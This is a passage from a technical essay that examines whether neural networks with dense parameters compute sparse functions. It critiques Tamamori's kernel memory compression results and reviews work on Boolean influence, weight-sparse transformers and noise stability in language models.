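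In the same study, Tamamori also stored 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, each converted into 512 bits using features from a trained image network. The memory recalled all of them essentially perfectly, even with 10% of the bits flipped. Real images share structure, so some of these bits may be informative about others. An influence profile for this memory would be a better test of feature selection, particularly if the same inputs remained influential when the network stored a different sample of images.

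### What would establish sparsity

A convincing test would start by reporting the sorted influences for many neurons from several independently trained networks. Readers could then see how many inputs account for 90% of the cross-influence. The absolute sizes of the influences also matter, because the sum of the influences outside a chosen group of inputs gives an upper bound on how often the best function of that group alone disagrees with the neuron.

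A null model for this memory is easy to build by keeping the size of each dual variable, giving it a random sign and measuring the influences again. This preserves the kernel and the stored patterns but removes anything that training encoded in the signs. If the trained neurons have much higher Gini coefficients than the randomised ones, chance sums can't explain the inequality. The coefficients would still have to be far above 0.3 to indicate dependence on a few inputs.

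The most direct test is to keep only the supposedly important inputs and check whether the function is preserved. Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, show that a Gini coefficient can't replace such a test, because the scores that concentrate importance most strongly may not best identify the inputs a network needs. They pruned an image classifier by different amounts and calculated the Gini coefficient of its saliency maps, which score the importance of each pixel. They also removed the highest-scoring pixels and measured how far accuracy fell. With Integrated Gradients, one of their two scoring methods, the Gini coefficient peaked near 20% pruning, where the removal test results had barely changed. Those results were best at 50–70% pruning.

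For Tamamori's memory, the analyst could keep the target neuron and its ten most influential neighbours, redraw the other 89 at random and check whether the target's next state stays the same. If the starting states are uniformly random, the neuron in the idealised example copies its own state about 96% of the time, so agreement would be high even if all the neighbours were redrawn. High agreement on such states would therefore not show that the ten neighbours are useful.

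A better test would start from a stored pattern with the target neuron's bit flipped and check whether the neuron still corrects it. In the idealised example, ten neighbours would be far too few, because redrawing the other 89 leaves about 45 neurons wrong, including the target. The stored pattern then contributes only about 0.08 towards the correct state, while the copying tendency contributes 0.71 towards the wrong one. The stored pattern outweighs copying only when fewer than about 18 neurons are wrong, so roughly 65 of the 99 neighbours would have to keep their correct values.

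If ten neighbours were enough to repair an error in the real network, but ten chosen at random were not, that would be strong evidence of a sparse function. Repeating the test with 20, 40 and 60 neighbours would show how many inputs the memory needs for the repair.

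## How dense parameters can carry a sparse function

Tamamori's influence profile does not establish that the kernel memory computes a sparse function. But a network with dense parameters can compute one, and an example with 20 weights is enough to prove it.

### Twenty weights that compute one input

Take four inputs, each ±1, and four hidden units:

z₁ = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/2
z₂ = (x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄)/2
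z₃ = (x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)/2
z₄ = (x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + x₄)/2

Let the output be (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄)/2. All 20 weights are +1/2 or −1/2. In the output, x₁ appears four times with coefficient 1/4, while each of the other inputs appears twice with +1/4 and twice with −1/4 and so cancels. The output is therefore exactly x₁, which has influence 1, and the other three inputs have influence 0.

The example works because the signs in the hidden layer form a Hadamard matrix, a square matrix of ±1 entries whose columns are orthogonal. Dividing the matrix by 2 gives every column length 1. If W is the resulting matrix of hidden weights and v is its first column, then WᵀW is the identity, so v·Wx = x₁. The same construction with 128 inputs has 16,512 weights, all with the same absolute value, and its output still depends on only one input. A pair of ReLU units can replace each linear hidden unit z, because ReLU(z)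 − ReLU(−z) = z.

Rounding the weights to one bit loses nothing here, since each weight already has one of two values. But deleting the output weight on z₁ changes the function to (3x₁ − x₂ − x₃ − x₄)/4. The squared influence is now 9/16 for x₁ and 1/16 for each of the other three inputs.

The damage is slight, though, if only the sign of the output matters, because the sign still follows x₁ on 14 of the 16 input strings and the output is zero on the other two. Larger versions tolerate pruning even better. Deleting a random 10% of the output weights lowers the coefficient of x₁ to 0.9 and gives the other inputs a combined standard deviation of 0.3, so the sign is wrong on about 0.13% of strings. Each hidden unit contributes a small share of the output, so losing a few changes it little. The example therefore proves that dense weights can carry a sparse function, but it does not reproduce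 the sensitivity to pruning that Tamamori found.

### Few connections and no functional sparsity

A sparsely connected network can also compute a function that depends on every input. An XOR gate outputs whether its two inputs differ, and with ±1 values its output is their product, up to sign. A tree of 99 such gates computes the parity of 100 inputs, so every input has influence 1.

The tree has very few connections. Two ReLU units compute a gate, because x₁x₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) − 1. The first level has 50 gates and therefore 100 units, each of which reads two inputs. It uses 200 of the 10,000 weights in a fully connected layer of that size.

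All four combinations of the two properties are possible:

| | Output depends on one input | Output depends on every input |
|---|---|---|
| Most weights non-zero | Hadamard network | majority neuron with equal weights |
| Few weights non-zero | a single weight on x₁ | tree of XOR gates |

Neither property implies the other, so we cannot infer how many inputs matter from a count of non-zero weights, or how many weights a network needs from its influence profile.

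### A dual variable belongs to a pattern

In a kernel machine, sparse parameters and sparse input dependence are even less closely related, because each parameter belongs to a stored pattern rather than an input. If training removed all but one of a neuron's 300 dual variables, its potential would be α·K(s, ξ), which depends only on how many of the 100 neurons disagree with the pattern ξ. Every input would therefore have the same squared influence.

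This potential would never change sign, since K is always positive. But the update rule in Tamamori's 2025 letter allows a threshold. With a threshold near the typical similarity, the neuron's output would depend on whether most of the 100 inputs match their values in ξ, and each input would have an influence of about 0.08.

When only two dual variables remain, equal in size and opposite in sign, the neuron's output indicates which of the two patterns is nearer to the input vector. It depends only on the roughly 50 inputs where the patterns differ, each with an influence of about 0.11.

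An L1 penalty on the dual variables therefore need not produce sparse input dependence. At this kernel width, the first-degree coefficients mostly determine the influences. If k dual variables of equal size remain nonzero, each first-degree coefficient is proportional to a sum of k random signs. The Gini coefficient of the absolute values is 0 for k = 1, 0.50 for k = 2, 0.25 for k = 3 and 0.46 for k = 4, and it approaches 0.41 as k grows. However many patterns the penalty removes, the Gini coefficient stays well below the 0.90 of a neuron that depends on ten inputs.

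### Rounding and pruning the kernel memory

Tamamori trained each memory at full precision, then compressed it. Rounding to k bits places 2ᵏ equally spaced levels from the smallest weight to the largest and moves each weight to the nearest level. If the weights ran from −3.6 to 3.6, the 2-bit levels would be −3.6, −1.2, 1.2 and 3.6. One-bit rounding keeps only whether a weight is above or below the mean or median. Pruning sets a chosen fraction of the weights to zero, starting with the smallest in absolute value.

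In the main test, Tamamori started the network at a stored pattern, updated it once and counted the neurons that were still correct. Over ten trials, each with new random patterns, accuracy was perfect at 2 bits and remained high at 1 bit. Pruning 10% of the weights reduced accuracy markedly, and it kept falling rapidly with further pruning.

The memory could also still repair errors after rounding. When Tamamori flipped 20% of a pattern's bits, the 2-bit network ended with more than 85% of bits correct, about the same as the full-precision network.

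The trained dual variables cluster around +3 and −3, with few values near zero. Rounding them to four levels moves most of them only slightly, often away from zero. This can raise the stability margin, which is the average amount by which the potential favours the correct bit. Pruning soon starts removing weights from the two clusters, because almost none are near zero.

Tamamori repeated the experiments with 200 patterns instead of 300 and found the same asymmetry. Tamamori also tested patterns whose entries were uniformly random between −1 and 1, with the sign of each entry as the target. With a narrower kernel, γ = 0.1, the network recovered every sign even after rounding to 1 bit, but again lost accuracy steadily under pruning. The robustness to rounding therefore does not depend on storing binary patterns.

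### The symmetry-breaking explanation

Tamamori explains the two clusters by analogy with symmetry breaking in physics, where a system leaves an unstable balanced state and settles into one of several stable ones. The regularization penalty pulls the dual variables towards zero, while the logistic loss pushes them away from it, because larger potentials make the stored bits more certain. Tamamori hypothesises that on the Ridge of Optimization the loss has the stronger effect, so zero becomes unstable and each dual variable settles near one of two stable values.

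The other half of Tamamori's explanation is that the network uses only a few of its inputs, which he infers from the influence profile. He calls the representation "holographic", meaning that it is spread across the parameters, sensitive to their removal but robust to small changes in them.

The training loss, however, has only one minimum. Tamamori gives its matrix of second derivatives for one neuron as KDK + λK, where D is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers. For distinct patterns K is positive definite, so the loss curves upwards in every direction. Zero is not a balanced state either, because when every dual variable is zero and the neuron assigns probability 1/2 to every target bit, the gradient already depends on which patterns have bit +1 and which have bit −1.

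The two clusters correspond to the two possible target bits. At the minimum, the stationarity condition requires each dual variable to have the same sign as the bit it was trained on. The stored data determine the sign, so no symmetry has to break.

### A simpler explanation: one dual variable per stored bit

A different explanation, not Tamamori's, starts from the fact that the memory has exactly one dual variable for each bit it stores. It stores 300 patterns of 100 random bits each, and each dual variable links one pattern to one neuron, so there are 30,000 stored bits and 30,000 dual variables.

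When the network is in a stored pattern, the state's similarity to that pattern is 1, and its similarity to any other stored pattern is about 0.02. The neuron's potential is therefore its dual variable for that pattern plus about 0.02 times each of the other 299. In the idealised network described earlier, where every dual variable has size 3, the other patterns add about 0.7 in the correct direction, so most of the support for a stored bit comes from its own dual variable. The contribution from the other patterns varies randomly, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 if the neuron's stored bits are split evenly between +1 and −1, and about 1.1 if each bit is an independent coin flip.

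This also predicts where the clusters should lie. Let a be the typical size of a dual variable. With the average support from other patterns, the potential at a stored pattern is about 1.24a. The stationarity condition with λ = 0.01, the value in the 2025 letter, then gives

a = 100/(1 + e^(1.24a))

The solution is about 2.9, close to the observed 3.0. The match is suggestive, but the compression study does not state λ, and incomplete training would also move the clusters. With the letter's learning rate of 0.1, they would be near ±2.5 after 200 steps, by a rough calculation.

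A rounded dual variable still supports its bit as long as it keeps its sign and a substantial size. One-bit rounding turns the dual variables into a copy of the stored patterns, up to a common scale, so a designer could build the rounded memory without training. In that memory, each pattern contributes its own bit, with a weight equal to the pattern's similarity to the current state.

Training gives larger dual variables to a neuron's rarer bit value, and one-bit rounding removes this useful adjustment. When the dual variables are all the same size, the votes for the more common value could overwhelm a rarer bit, but only if one value outnumbered the other by about 60 among the 300 patterns, which is very unlikely for random bits. This explains why one-bit accuracy could be high without being perfect. In the test with continuous patterns, the similarity between different patterns was only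 about 0.002, so even a large imbalance would not cause errors.

The same reasoning explains why Tamamori found that 2-bit rounding became catastrophic off the Ridge, near γ = 0.01. At that width, two random patterns have a similarity of about 0.14, so the other 299 patterns make contributions much larger than the bit's own. Those contributions have to cancel accurately, and coarse rounding disturbs the cancellation.

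Pruning a dual variable removes the main support for one bit but does not always make that bit wrong. The test starts from the correct pattern, where the memory's tendency to copy its present state helps. A bit with a small dual variable also gets more support than average from other patterns, which is why the variable can be small. At the minimum, a dual variable of size 2.4 implies a potential of about 3.7, of which the other patterns supply 1.3.

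Deleting only that variable would leave the bit correct. Pruning 10% of the whole memory removes 3,000 dual variables, about 30 per neuron, and the smallest ones mostly belong to the neuron's more common bit value. Each deletion lowers the support for other patterns with that value by about 0.05, so a net loss of 27 variables of one sign would cancel the 1.3. Errors should therefore occur mainly in neurons whose stored bits are unbalanced, and mainly among the bits whose own dual variables were deleted. No more than about 10% of all bits should fail.

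Pruning should hurt error correction more directly. If neuron j is in the wrong state and its dual variable for the pattern is zero, the pattern does not help correct it. The other patterns' tendency to copy the neuron's current state then usually keeps it wrong.

The asymmetry between rounding and pruning does not depend on which inputs influence the neuron, and would appear even if all the other neurons had equal influence. It also does not require a holographic code. The Hadamard network spreads its function over many weights, so it tolerates the loss of 10% of its output weights. The kernel memory's high sensitivity to pruning is easier to explain if each parameter has a separate function and few others can replace it.

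### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The clearest test would change the number of relevant inputs while keeping the number of dual variables fixed. An experimenter could add a target neuron to the memory and exclude the target's own state from its input. The target's stored bits would copy those of a single other neuron in one version and be the majority of 99 other neurons in another. After checking that the influence profiles differ, the experimenter would round and prune both versions. The two should respond differently to this compression if functional sparsity causes the asymmetry, but in much the same way if one dual variable supports each bit.

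Three other tests need only small changes to Tamamori's experiments:

- **Locate the errors.** After pruning, compare the failed bits with the deleted dual variables. The simpler explanation predicts that nearly all failures fall on deleted entries, while a holographic code should spread them more widely.
- **Skip the training.** Set every dual variable to the bit it is supposed to store, then round and prune. If the asymmetry remains, training does not have to create it.
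- **Move the clusters.** With fully converged training, reducing λ from 0.01 to 0.001 should move the clusters from about ±2.9 to about ±4.4. At γ = 0.1, where binary patterns have almost no similarity to each other, they should be narrower and lie near ±3.4.

The last test can distinguish between the two explanations. Tamamori expects the two clusters to be specific to the Ridge and attributes the robustness at larger γ partly to smaller weights. The simpler explanation predicts clear clusters at larger γ too, with slightly larger weights. An earlier study by Tamamori found that for γ above 0.05, adding more patterns barely changes the stability of a stored pattern, and suggested that each pattern is stabilised independently. In this range, one dual variable per bit should be the most accurate description.

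### Dense circuits that training finds

Whatever explains the kernel memory, training does produce dense circuits for small functions in other networks. *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) trained a network to compute the AND of every pair among 100 binary inputs, with exactly three inputs on at a time. Each of the 4,950 ANDs depends on only two inputs. The network had 1,000 ReLU neurons followed by a layer of linear readouts.

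Training produced a dense solution, in which every neuron uses every input and contributes to every output, although a solution connecting each neuron to only a few inputs was also possible. Each neuron's input weights took only two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, in no discernible pattern.

To see how this works, pick two inputs and sort the neurons by the weights they give them. Class A has 0.1 on both, class C has −0.25 on both, and classes B1 and B2 have one of each. In Newgas's simplified example, the bias is 0.05 and no other input is on. Each class then responds as follows:

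| Neuron class | Neither input on | Only the first on | Only the second on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 (0.1 on the first input) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 (0.1 on the second input) | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Readout, 4(A − B1 − B2 + C) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The readout in the last row is the AND of the two inputs. The readout for another pair uses the same neurons grouped into different classes, so one set of neurons can be used for all 4,950 functions. A third active input disturbs each neuron, but the effect varies across neurons, so averaging over many of them reduces the error.

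Newgas gives two reasons why training favours the dense solution. First, averaging reduces error. By an approximate calculation, the error variance of the dense circuit shrinks in proportion to 1/d for d neurons, while that of the sparse construction shrinks only about as fast as 1/√d, ignoring logarithms. Second, weight decay penalises squared weights, so reading a total of 1 through a single weight incurs a penalty of 1, while reading it through 100 weights of 0.01 incurs only 0.01. The network did not separate the computations even when it had enough neurons to give each pair its own neuron.

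The outputs are sparse functions only on the kind of input the network was trained for. Uniformly random strings would turn on about 50 of the 100 inputs. By Newgas's variance formula, the disturbance at each neuron would then have a standard deviation of about 1.1, several times larger than the differences in the table. An influence profile measured on such strings would probably show dependence on many inputs. Newgas found that training began to produce cruder solutions instead of the dense circuit once about ten inputs were on together.

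A function of a few inputs can also require many parameters because of the network's form. *Learning Neural Networks with Sparse Activations* (Awasthi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) studies networks in which only a few hidden units are active on any one input. Such a network can compute any function of three ±1 inputs with eight units, one for each setting of those inputs. The unit for the setting (a₁, a₂, a₃) computes ReLU(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃ − 2), which is 1 on that setting and 0 on the others. If the function's output is ±1, deleting any unit makes the output zero on one setting, so the network needs all eight. A function of ten inputs would need 1,024 units in this form.

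Different inputs activate different units, so sparse activation does not identify a fixed set of weights that an engineer could delete. It also does not imply that the function is sparse. For networks with one active unit at a time and bounded weights, Awasthi and colleagues prove an upper bound on total influence that grows roughly as √n, the same rate as the total influence of a majority vote.

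### Networks trained with few non-zero weights

If a network's weights are dense partly because of how it represents its function, a different training method should produce sparser weights at similar performance. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), using small language models trained on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually reduced the number of entries they kept, until only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero in the sparsest models.

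For simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, they then searched each model for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed level of performance. They deleted units by freezing them at their average activation. Across 20 tasks, the circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same overall loss. The circuit for closing strings had only nine connections.

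The sparse models require 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Dense weights may therefore be an efficient way to learn a task even if the task does not require them. Two models with equal loss can also compute different functions, so this comparison is weaker evidence than an exact rewriting of one network would be.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main results but presents evidence that the extracted circuits do not match the computations the models perform. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing units at their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

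Making a trained dense model sparse may not preserve its original mechanism either. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes GPT-2's attention connections sparse. On two tasks, only about 40–50% of the most important attention heads were the same before and after, so the training did more than prune the dense model.

A method that stays closer to the original weights rewrites each dense matrix as a product of two sparse ones. For example, the standard 1,024 × 1,024 Hadamard matrix has 1,048,576 non-zero entries, but it equals the product of two matrices with 32,768 non-zero entries each. Replacing it with that product cuts the number of non-zero parameters by a factor of 16 without changing the function.

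Trained matrices rarely have such a regular structure, so Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate each matrix with two sparse factors. They choose the factors to reproduce the matrix's outputs on typical activations, which concentrates the error in directions the model seldom uses. In tests on models including GPT-2 and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, the resulting circuits needed fewer active connections than those from competing methods to reach the same performance targets. They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small at once, but then had to retrain the non-zero values to stop the errors accumulating.

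Individual weights in sparse models also seem to have more specific functions. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) deleted single weights and used a language model to write a short rule for when each deletion mattered. For example, one weight in the model from Gao and colleagues mattered at the words "import" and "from". Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested each rule on new text by checking whether restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid most of the damage, and whether restoring it everywhere else did not.

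A rule passed reliably for 15% and 9.6% of the sampled non-zero weights in two sparse models, and for 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. The rules could refer only to nearby words, so weights with more complex roles would have failed the test. If the simpler explanation of the kernel memory is right, its dense parameters are an exception to this pattern, because each dual variable has an obvious role in supporting one neuron's bit in one stored pattern.

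## What influence-type measurements show in perceptrons and transformers

Tamamori's profile covers one neuron in one kind of memory. Researchers have also looked for sparse dependence in more common networks, but most measured something other than Boolean influence, on inputs that ranged from random pixels to ordinary text. Their results are evidence about functional sparsity only to the extent that the measured quantity tracks influence.

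### Perceptrons trained on handwritten digits

A multilayer perceptron passes its inputs through layers of units, each of which applies a non-linear function to a weighted sum. Swingler trained one on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, after converting each image's 784 pixels to black or white. The network had 20 hidden units and one output for each digit. It classified 89% of test images correctly, which is poor for this task but good enough to illustrate the analysis.

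Swingler's method then ran the network on 50,000 random pixel strings and estimated the first-degree Walsh coefficient of each pixel for each output. The output for the digit 1 relied on very few pixels. Four or five near the centre raised it, and a small number at the top left and bottom right lowered it. The network should therefore perform badly when those pixels are noisy.

Swingler trained a second network, flipping a random 10% of an image's pixels each time it was shown. Accuracy rose to 93%, and for some digits the large coefficients spread over many more pixels, because the network could no longer rely on any single one. By contrast, Chalasani and colleagues found that training on deliberately chosen perturbations concentrated the attributions, though they measured attributions on particular images, not on random pixels.

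The square of a first-degree coefficient is a lower bound on a pixel's squared influence. When Swingler rebuilt each network's outputs from the first-degree terms alone, the root mean squared error was 0.17 for the plain network and 0.32 for the network trained with noise.

An error of 0.32 corresponds to a mean squared error of about 0.102. Sampling noise in the 784 coefficients contributes at most 784/50,000, or about 0.016, which leaves at least 0.086 for the missing higher-degree terms. An output between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, so these terms account for at least a third of the variance. The noise-trained network therefore depends heavily on combinations of pixels that the first-degree map leaves out.

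The plain network's first-degree error of 0.17 is harder to interpret. Swingler takes it as a sign that the first-degree terms capture most of the function, but does not report the variance of the outputs. If that variance were only 0.03 on random pixels, a constant would fit almost as well. The same problem affects a third network, trained on images shifted by up to four pixels. Swingler expected the shifts to make single pixels less useful and pairs more useful, yet the first-degree error fell to 0.10. That network may rely on single pixels, or its outputs may vary less on random pixels.

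### A task where the first-degree map is blank

Another of Swingler's networks learned to score the left–right symmetry of an image. Its first-degree coefficients were all close to zero, and its second-degree coefficients linked each pixel to its mirror image.

Suppose each matching pair of mirrored pixels adds 1 to the score. With ±1 pixels, a pair xᵢ, xⱼ contributes (1 + xᵢxⱼ)/2, which has no first-degree terms, yet each pixel in the pair has a squared influence of 1/4. Pixels in the centre column are their own mirror images, so they always match and have no influence. A first-degree map therefore shows zero for both groups, even though only the paired pixels affect the score.

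Swingler also tracked the coefficients during training. In one run, the error dropped sharply when the second-degree terms overtook the first-degree ones. In another run with the same architecture, the first-degree terms stayed dominant and the network got stuck on a poor approximation. That network would have appeared to depend on single pixels, although no single pixel is informative in this task.

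### Which token positions matter in a language model

Language models read tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token has no opposite value to flip to, so Haris and colleagues used geometric influence instead. For a smooth function f of real inputs, the geometric influence of input i is

average of |∂f/∂xᵢ|

that is, the average steepness of the output as xᵢ changes slightly. They computed gradients with respect to each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model.

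Geometric influence and Boolean influence agree exactly in one case, when a function with ±1 output is extended to real inputs through its Walsh expansion. Each input appears at most once in a term, so the function is a straight line in xᵢ when the other inputs are fixed. Its slope is half the change in output when xᵢ goes from −1 to +1. The absolute slope, averaged over all ±1 strings, is therefore the probability that flipping xᵢ changes the output, which is the Boolean influence.

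Real networks curve between those points, so the two measures can disagree completely. The function tanh(10x) goes from almost −1 to almost +1 when x flips from −1 to +1, but its slope at both ends is about 0.00000008. The function cos(20x) has the same value at −1 and +1, so a flip has no effect, but its slope at those points has magnitude about 18. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to an embedding, and most such changes don't produce another token's embedding.

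Haris and colleagues applied the measure to GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma-2B on sequences of 256 tokens. In each model, only 5 to 10 positions had at least a tenth of the total influence. Every position had some influence, so none of the models is an exact junta. Haris and colleagues compare the 5 to 10 positions with the 1,024 that Friedgut's junta theorem allows, and conclude that the theorem is far too loose to explain what the models do.

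That comparison is not very informative, because the allowance is larger than the number of positions, so no function of 256 tokens could exceed it. The allowance seems to come from setting the theorem's permitted error to a tenth of the total influence and its unknown constant to 1, which gives 2¹⁰. But the theorem limits how many inputs a good approximation needs, not how many inputs can pass a threshold. A much better limit is ten, since no more than ten positions can each hold a tenth of the total influence.

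At the lower end of the range, five positions, only 2% of the sequence, each hold at least a tenth of the total, so together they hold at least half. By the inequality used earlier for Tamamori's profile, the Gini coefficient is at least 0.48, compared with 0.305 and 0.347 in the kernel memory. So these models concentrate their influence, at least as measured by gradients.

The first and last positions were consistently the most influential. Haris and colleagues connect this with attention sinks, tokens at the start of a text that receive a lot of attention regardless of their content. A strong effect at the last position is less surprising in GPT-2 and Gemma, which predict the next token from that position.

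A profile by position also averages over many texts, which can hide sparse dependence. If the output depended on only five tokens in each text, but their positions changed from text to text, the averaged profile would be flat. The measurement can detect sparse dependence only when the same few positions matter in nearly every text.

### The case for noise stability

Haris and colleagues argue that total influence is a poor measure of simplicity for these models, partly because it doesn't extend naturally to real inputs. They propose noise stability, which measures the effect of applying noise to all the inputs at once. In the Boolean version, let y be a copy of x in which each input keeps its value with probability ρ and is otherwise redrawn at random. Noise stability is the average of f(x)f(y).

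The average of xᵢyᵢ is ρ, so the average of χ_S(x)χ_S(y) is ρ multiplied by itself once for each input in S. All the cross terms vanish, which leaves

Stab(f) = Σ ρ^|S| f̂(S)²

High-degree terms contribute little to noise stability. With ρ = 0.9, the majority of three inputs has noise stability 0.86, and the parity of 50 inputs has 0.005. For real inputs, Haris and colleagues use Gaussian noise and a different set of polynomials, but the formula has the same structure.

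If f is scaled so that its squared coefficients sum to 1, noise stability limits the weight W at degree T and above. Each unit of that weight loses at least 1 − ρ^T, so W is at most (1 − Stab)/(1 − ρ^T). Total influence gives its own limit, I(f)/T, because it counts each of those terms at least T times. For degree 15 and above, on 256 tokens, the two limits were:

| Model | Limit from noise stability | Limit from total influence |
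|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Gemma | 0.0157 | 0.043 |
| BERT | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0005 | 0.003 |

The noise stability limit is tighter for all four models, which makes it better evidence that they have low degree, but it does not explain why a few positions dominate. The dictator x₁ and the sum (x₁ + … + xₙ)/√n both have noise stability ρ because all their weight is on degree 1, even though the dictator depends on one input and the sum depends equally on all n. Both also have total influence 1, so only their individual influences distinguish them.

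Rewarding noise stability can speed up training. Haris and colleagues rewarded small transformers for giving similar outputs on clean and noisy copies of the same input. With this reward, a transformer learned addition modulo 113 in about 3,300 steps instead of 4,500.

### Masking words in a single text

In work on language models, the closest measurement to Boolean influence comes from masking. Each word in a given text is treated as a variable that equals +1 if the word is kept and −1 if a mask token replaces it. The model's output is then a real-valued function of these ±1 variables. *SPEX* (2025) applied the Walsh expansion to language models in this way. If every combination of masks is equally likely, an influence calculated from the expansion equals the squared influence defined earlier.

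*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of model runs by about a factor of ten. The method runs the model on randomly masked copies of a text, trains decision trees to predict its outputs, and computes the Walsh coefficients from the trees. It was used on film reviews of 256 to 512 words and on captioned images with 60 to 85 words and image patches. In both tasks, about 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full fitted expansion.

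A 256-word text has 32,897 possible terms of degree 2 or less, so 200 is a small fraction of them. Those 200 terms could still involve many words, since 200 first-degree terms could involve 200 different words. However, the large terms tend to overlap. When Butler and colleagues removed one word from the set for each large coefficient, the smaller set also had a large coefficient more than 80% of the time on average. They also give formulas for converting the coefficients into influences, which would allow a direct count of the words that matter.

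Each expansion describes the model's behaviour around one text. This avoids the averaging problem in a profile by position, but a short list of important words for one review does not show which words matter in the next.

### Neurons that depend on earlier neurons

*Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (Knittel and Pfister, 2026) comes closest to Tamamori's claim. It concludes that feedforward neurons in a transformer have sparse dependencies despite dense parameters. The inputs here are the activations of earlier parts of the model, not tokens.

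Every layer of a transformer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward block of neurons, which processes each token separately. Each component in these blocks adds a vector to a running total, the residual stream, and later neurons read from that total. Before its non-linear function, a feedforward neuron therefore computes a weighted sum:

z = Σ (c_s/Z)⟨w, u_s⟩ + b

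Here c_s is the activation of earlier component s, u_s is the vector it adds, w is the neuron's own list of input weights, b is a constant, and Z is a scaling factor from the model's normalisation step. The dot product ⟨w, u_s⟩ measures how well the component's vector lines up with what the neuron reads. Each component's score is the variance of its contribution:

score = ⟨w, u_s⟩² · Var(c_s/Z)

If the activations were independent fair ±1 bits and Z were constant, the variance would be constant too, and the score would be proportional to the squared influence of the component on z. In a real model, the activations are correlated, so their separate variances don't add up to the variance of z. The score also includes only a component's direct contribution, not its effects through the layers in between.

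To test the scores, Knittel and Pfister kept the highest-scoring components and replaced the activations of all the others with their averages. They did this for every feedforward neuron in four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and in Qwen2.5-0.5B. They then compared the resulting value of z with the original value on separate text.

With 10% of the components kept, the correlation between the two values was consistently strong. With 5%, the altered value still distinguished active from inactive neurons, with an AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) above 0.9 in most layers. In the first layer, keeping 1% reduced the match only slightly, because the current token's embedding largely determines the value there. Components chosen at random did much worse, with an AUROC between about 0.70 and 0.86 even when 25% were kept.

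A neuron in the last layer of the smallest GPT-2 has about 43,000 earlier components, so 5% is still over 2,000 of them. Most of these are inactive at any moment. Knittel and Pfister also silenced every earlier activation outside the top 5% of its layer, and the results hardly changed. The set of components that drives a neuron on one token is therefore much smaller, but it changes from token to token.

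Random selection is also a weak baseline, because keeping the largest alignments would beat keeping a random set even if a neuron's alignments were random. Suppose the contributions are independent, with equal activation variances and normally distributed alignments. The top 5% of components then account for 28% of the variance, which gives a correlation of 0.53 with the original value. If neurons are active 5% of the time, the AUROC would be about 0.81.

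The measured values are higher than that, so the dependence is probably more concentrated than random alignments alone would produce. But activation variances differ between components, which would raise the baseline. Shuffling each neuron's alignments among the components while leaving the activation variances in place would show how much concentration remains to be explained. Knittel and Pfister did try ranking by activation variance alone, and it gave clearly lower fidelity than the full score.

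Those tests treat each neuron separately. In a harder test, Knittel and Pfister applied every neuron's mask at once, so that errors could build up from layer to layer, and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. When they kept 75% of the connections, perplexity barely changed if they selected the connections by score, but rose noticeably if they selected them at random. As they kept fewer connections, selecting by score eventually lost its advantage over keeping the same, most variable components for every neuron. This happened with between 10% and 5% of connections kept in the two smaller GPT-2 models, around 15% in the two larger ones, and between 25% and 15% in Qwen2.5. The whole model therefore tolerates less sparsity than the single-neuron tests suggest.

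Knittel and Pfister note that their tests establish that the chosen components are sufficient, but not that they are necessary. Even when dependence between neurons is sparse, the output can depend on many tokens, because each chosen component may depend on the whole text.

### Why training may favour simple functions

The kernel theory of neural networks offers one explanation for simple functions. A very wide perceptron with random weights computes a random function, and by Yang and Salman's theorem on kernels, given earlier, the relevant kernel is diagonal in the Walsh basis. Each Walsh coefficient is then an independent normal variable, whose variance μ depends only on the degree of the term. A second kernel, the neural tangent kernel, has the same structure and describes training when the weights don't move far. If such a network learns from all possible inputs with a squared-error loss,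 each step multiplies the remaining error in a coefficient by

1 − 2αμ

where α is the learning rate and μ is now the tangent kernel's eigenvalue for that degree. Small differences in this factor add up. If 2αμ is 0.1 for one degree and 0.001 for another, then after 100 steps the first error has almost vanished and 90% of the second remains.

Gorji and colleagues saw this ordering in their ten-input networks. Each target function had five terms with equal coefficients, one of each degree from 1 to 5. In 125 runs with 200 training examples each, the networks on average learned the low-degree terms first and never properly learned the high-degree ones. They also learned low-degree terms that were not in the target. An influence profile of such a network would show too little influence for inputs that appear only in the high-degree terms, and some influence for inputs that have none in the target.

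The bias toward low degrees isn't universal. Yang and Salman drew 10,000 random networks with seven ±1 inputs and recorded the sign of each network's output as a Boolean function. With ReLU units, one function came up more than 10% of the time, because constant terms account for over 80% of the variance in such networks. With erf units, which have an S-shaped response, and large enough random weights, no function came up twice. In a 32-layer version, every odd-degree term had the same variance and every even-degree term had none, so the network had no bias toward any particular odd function.

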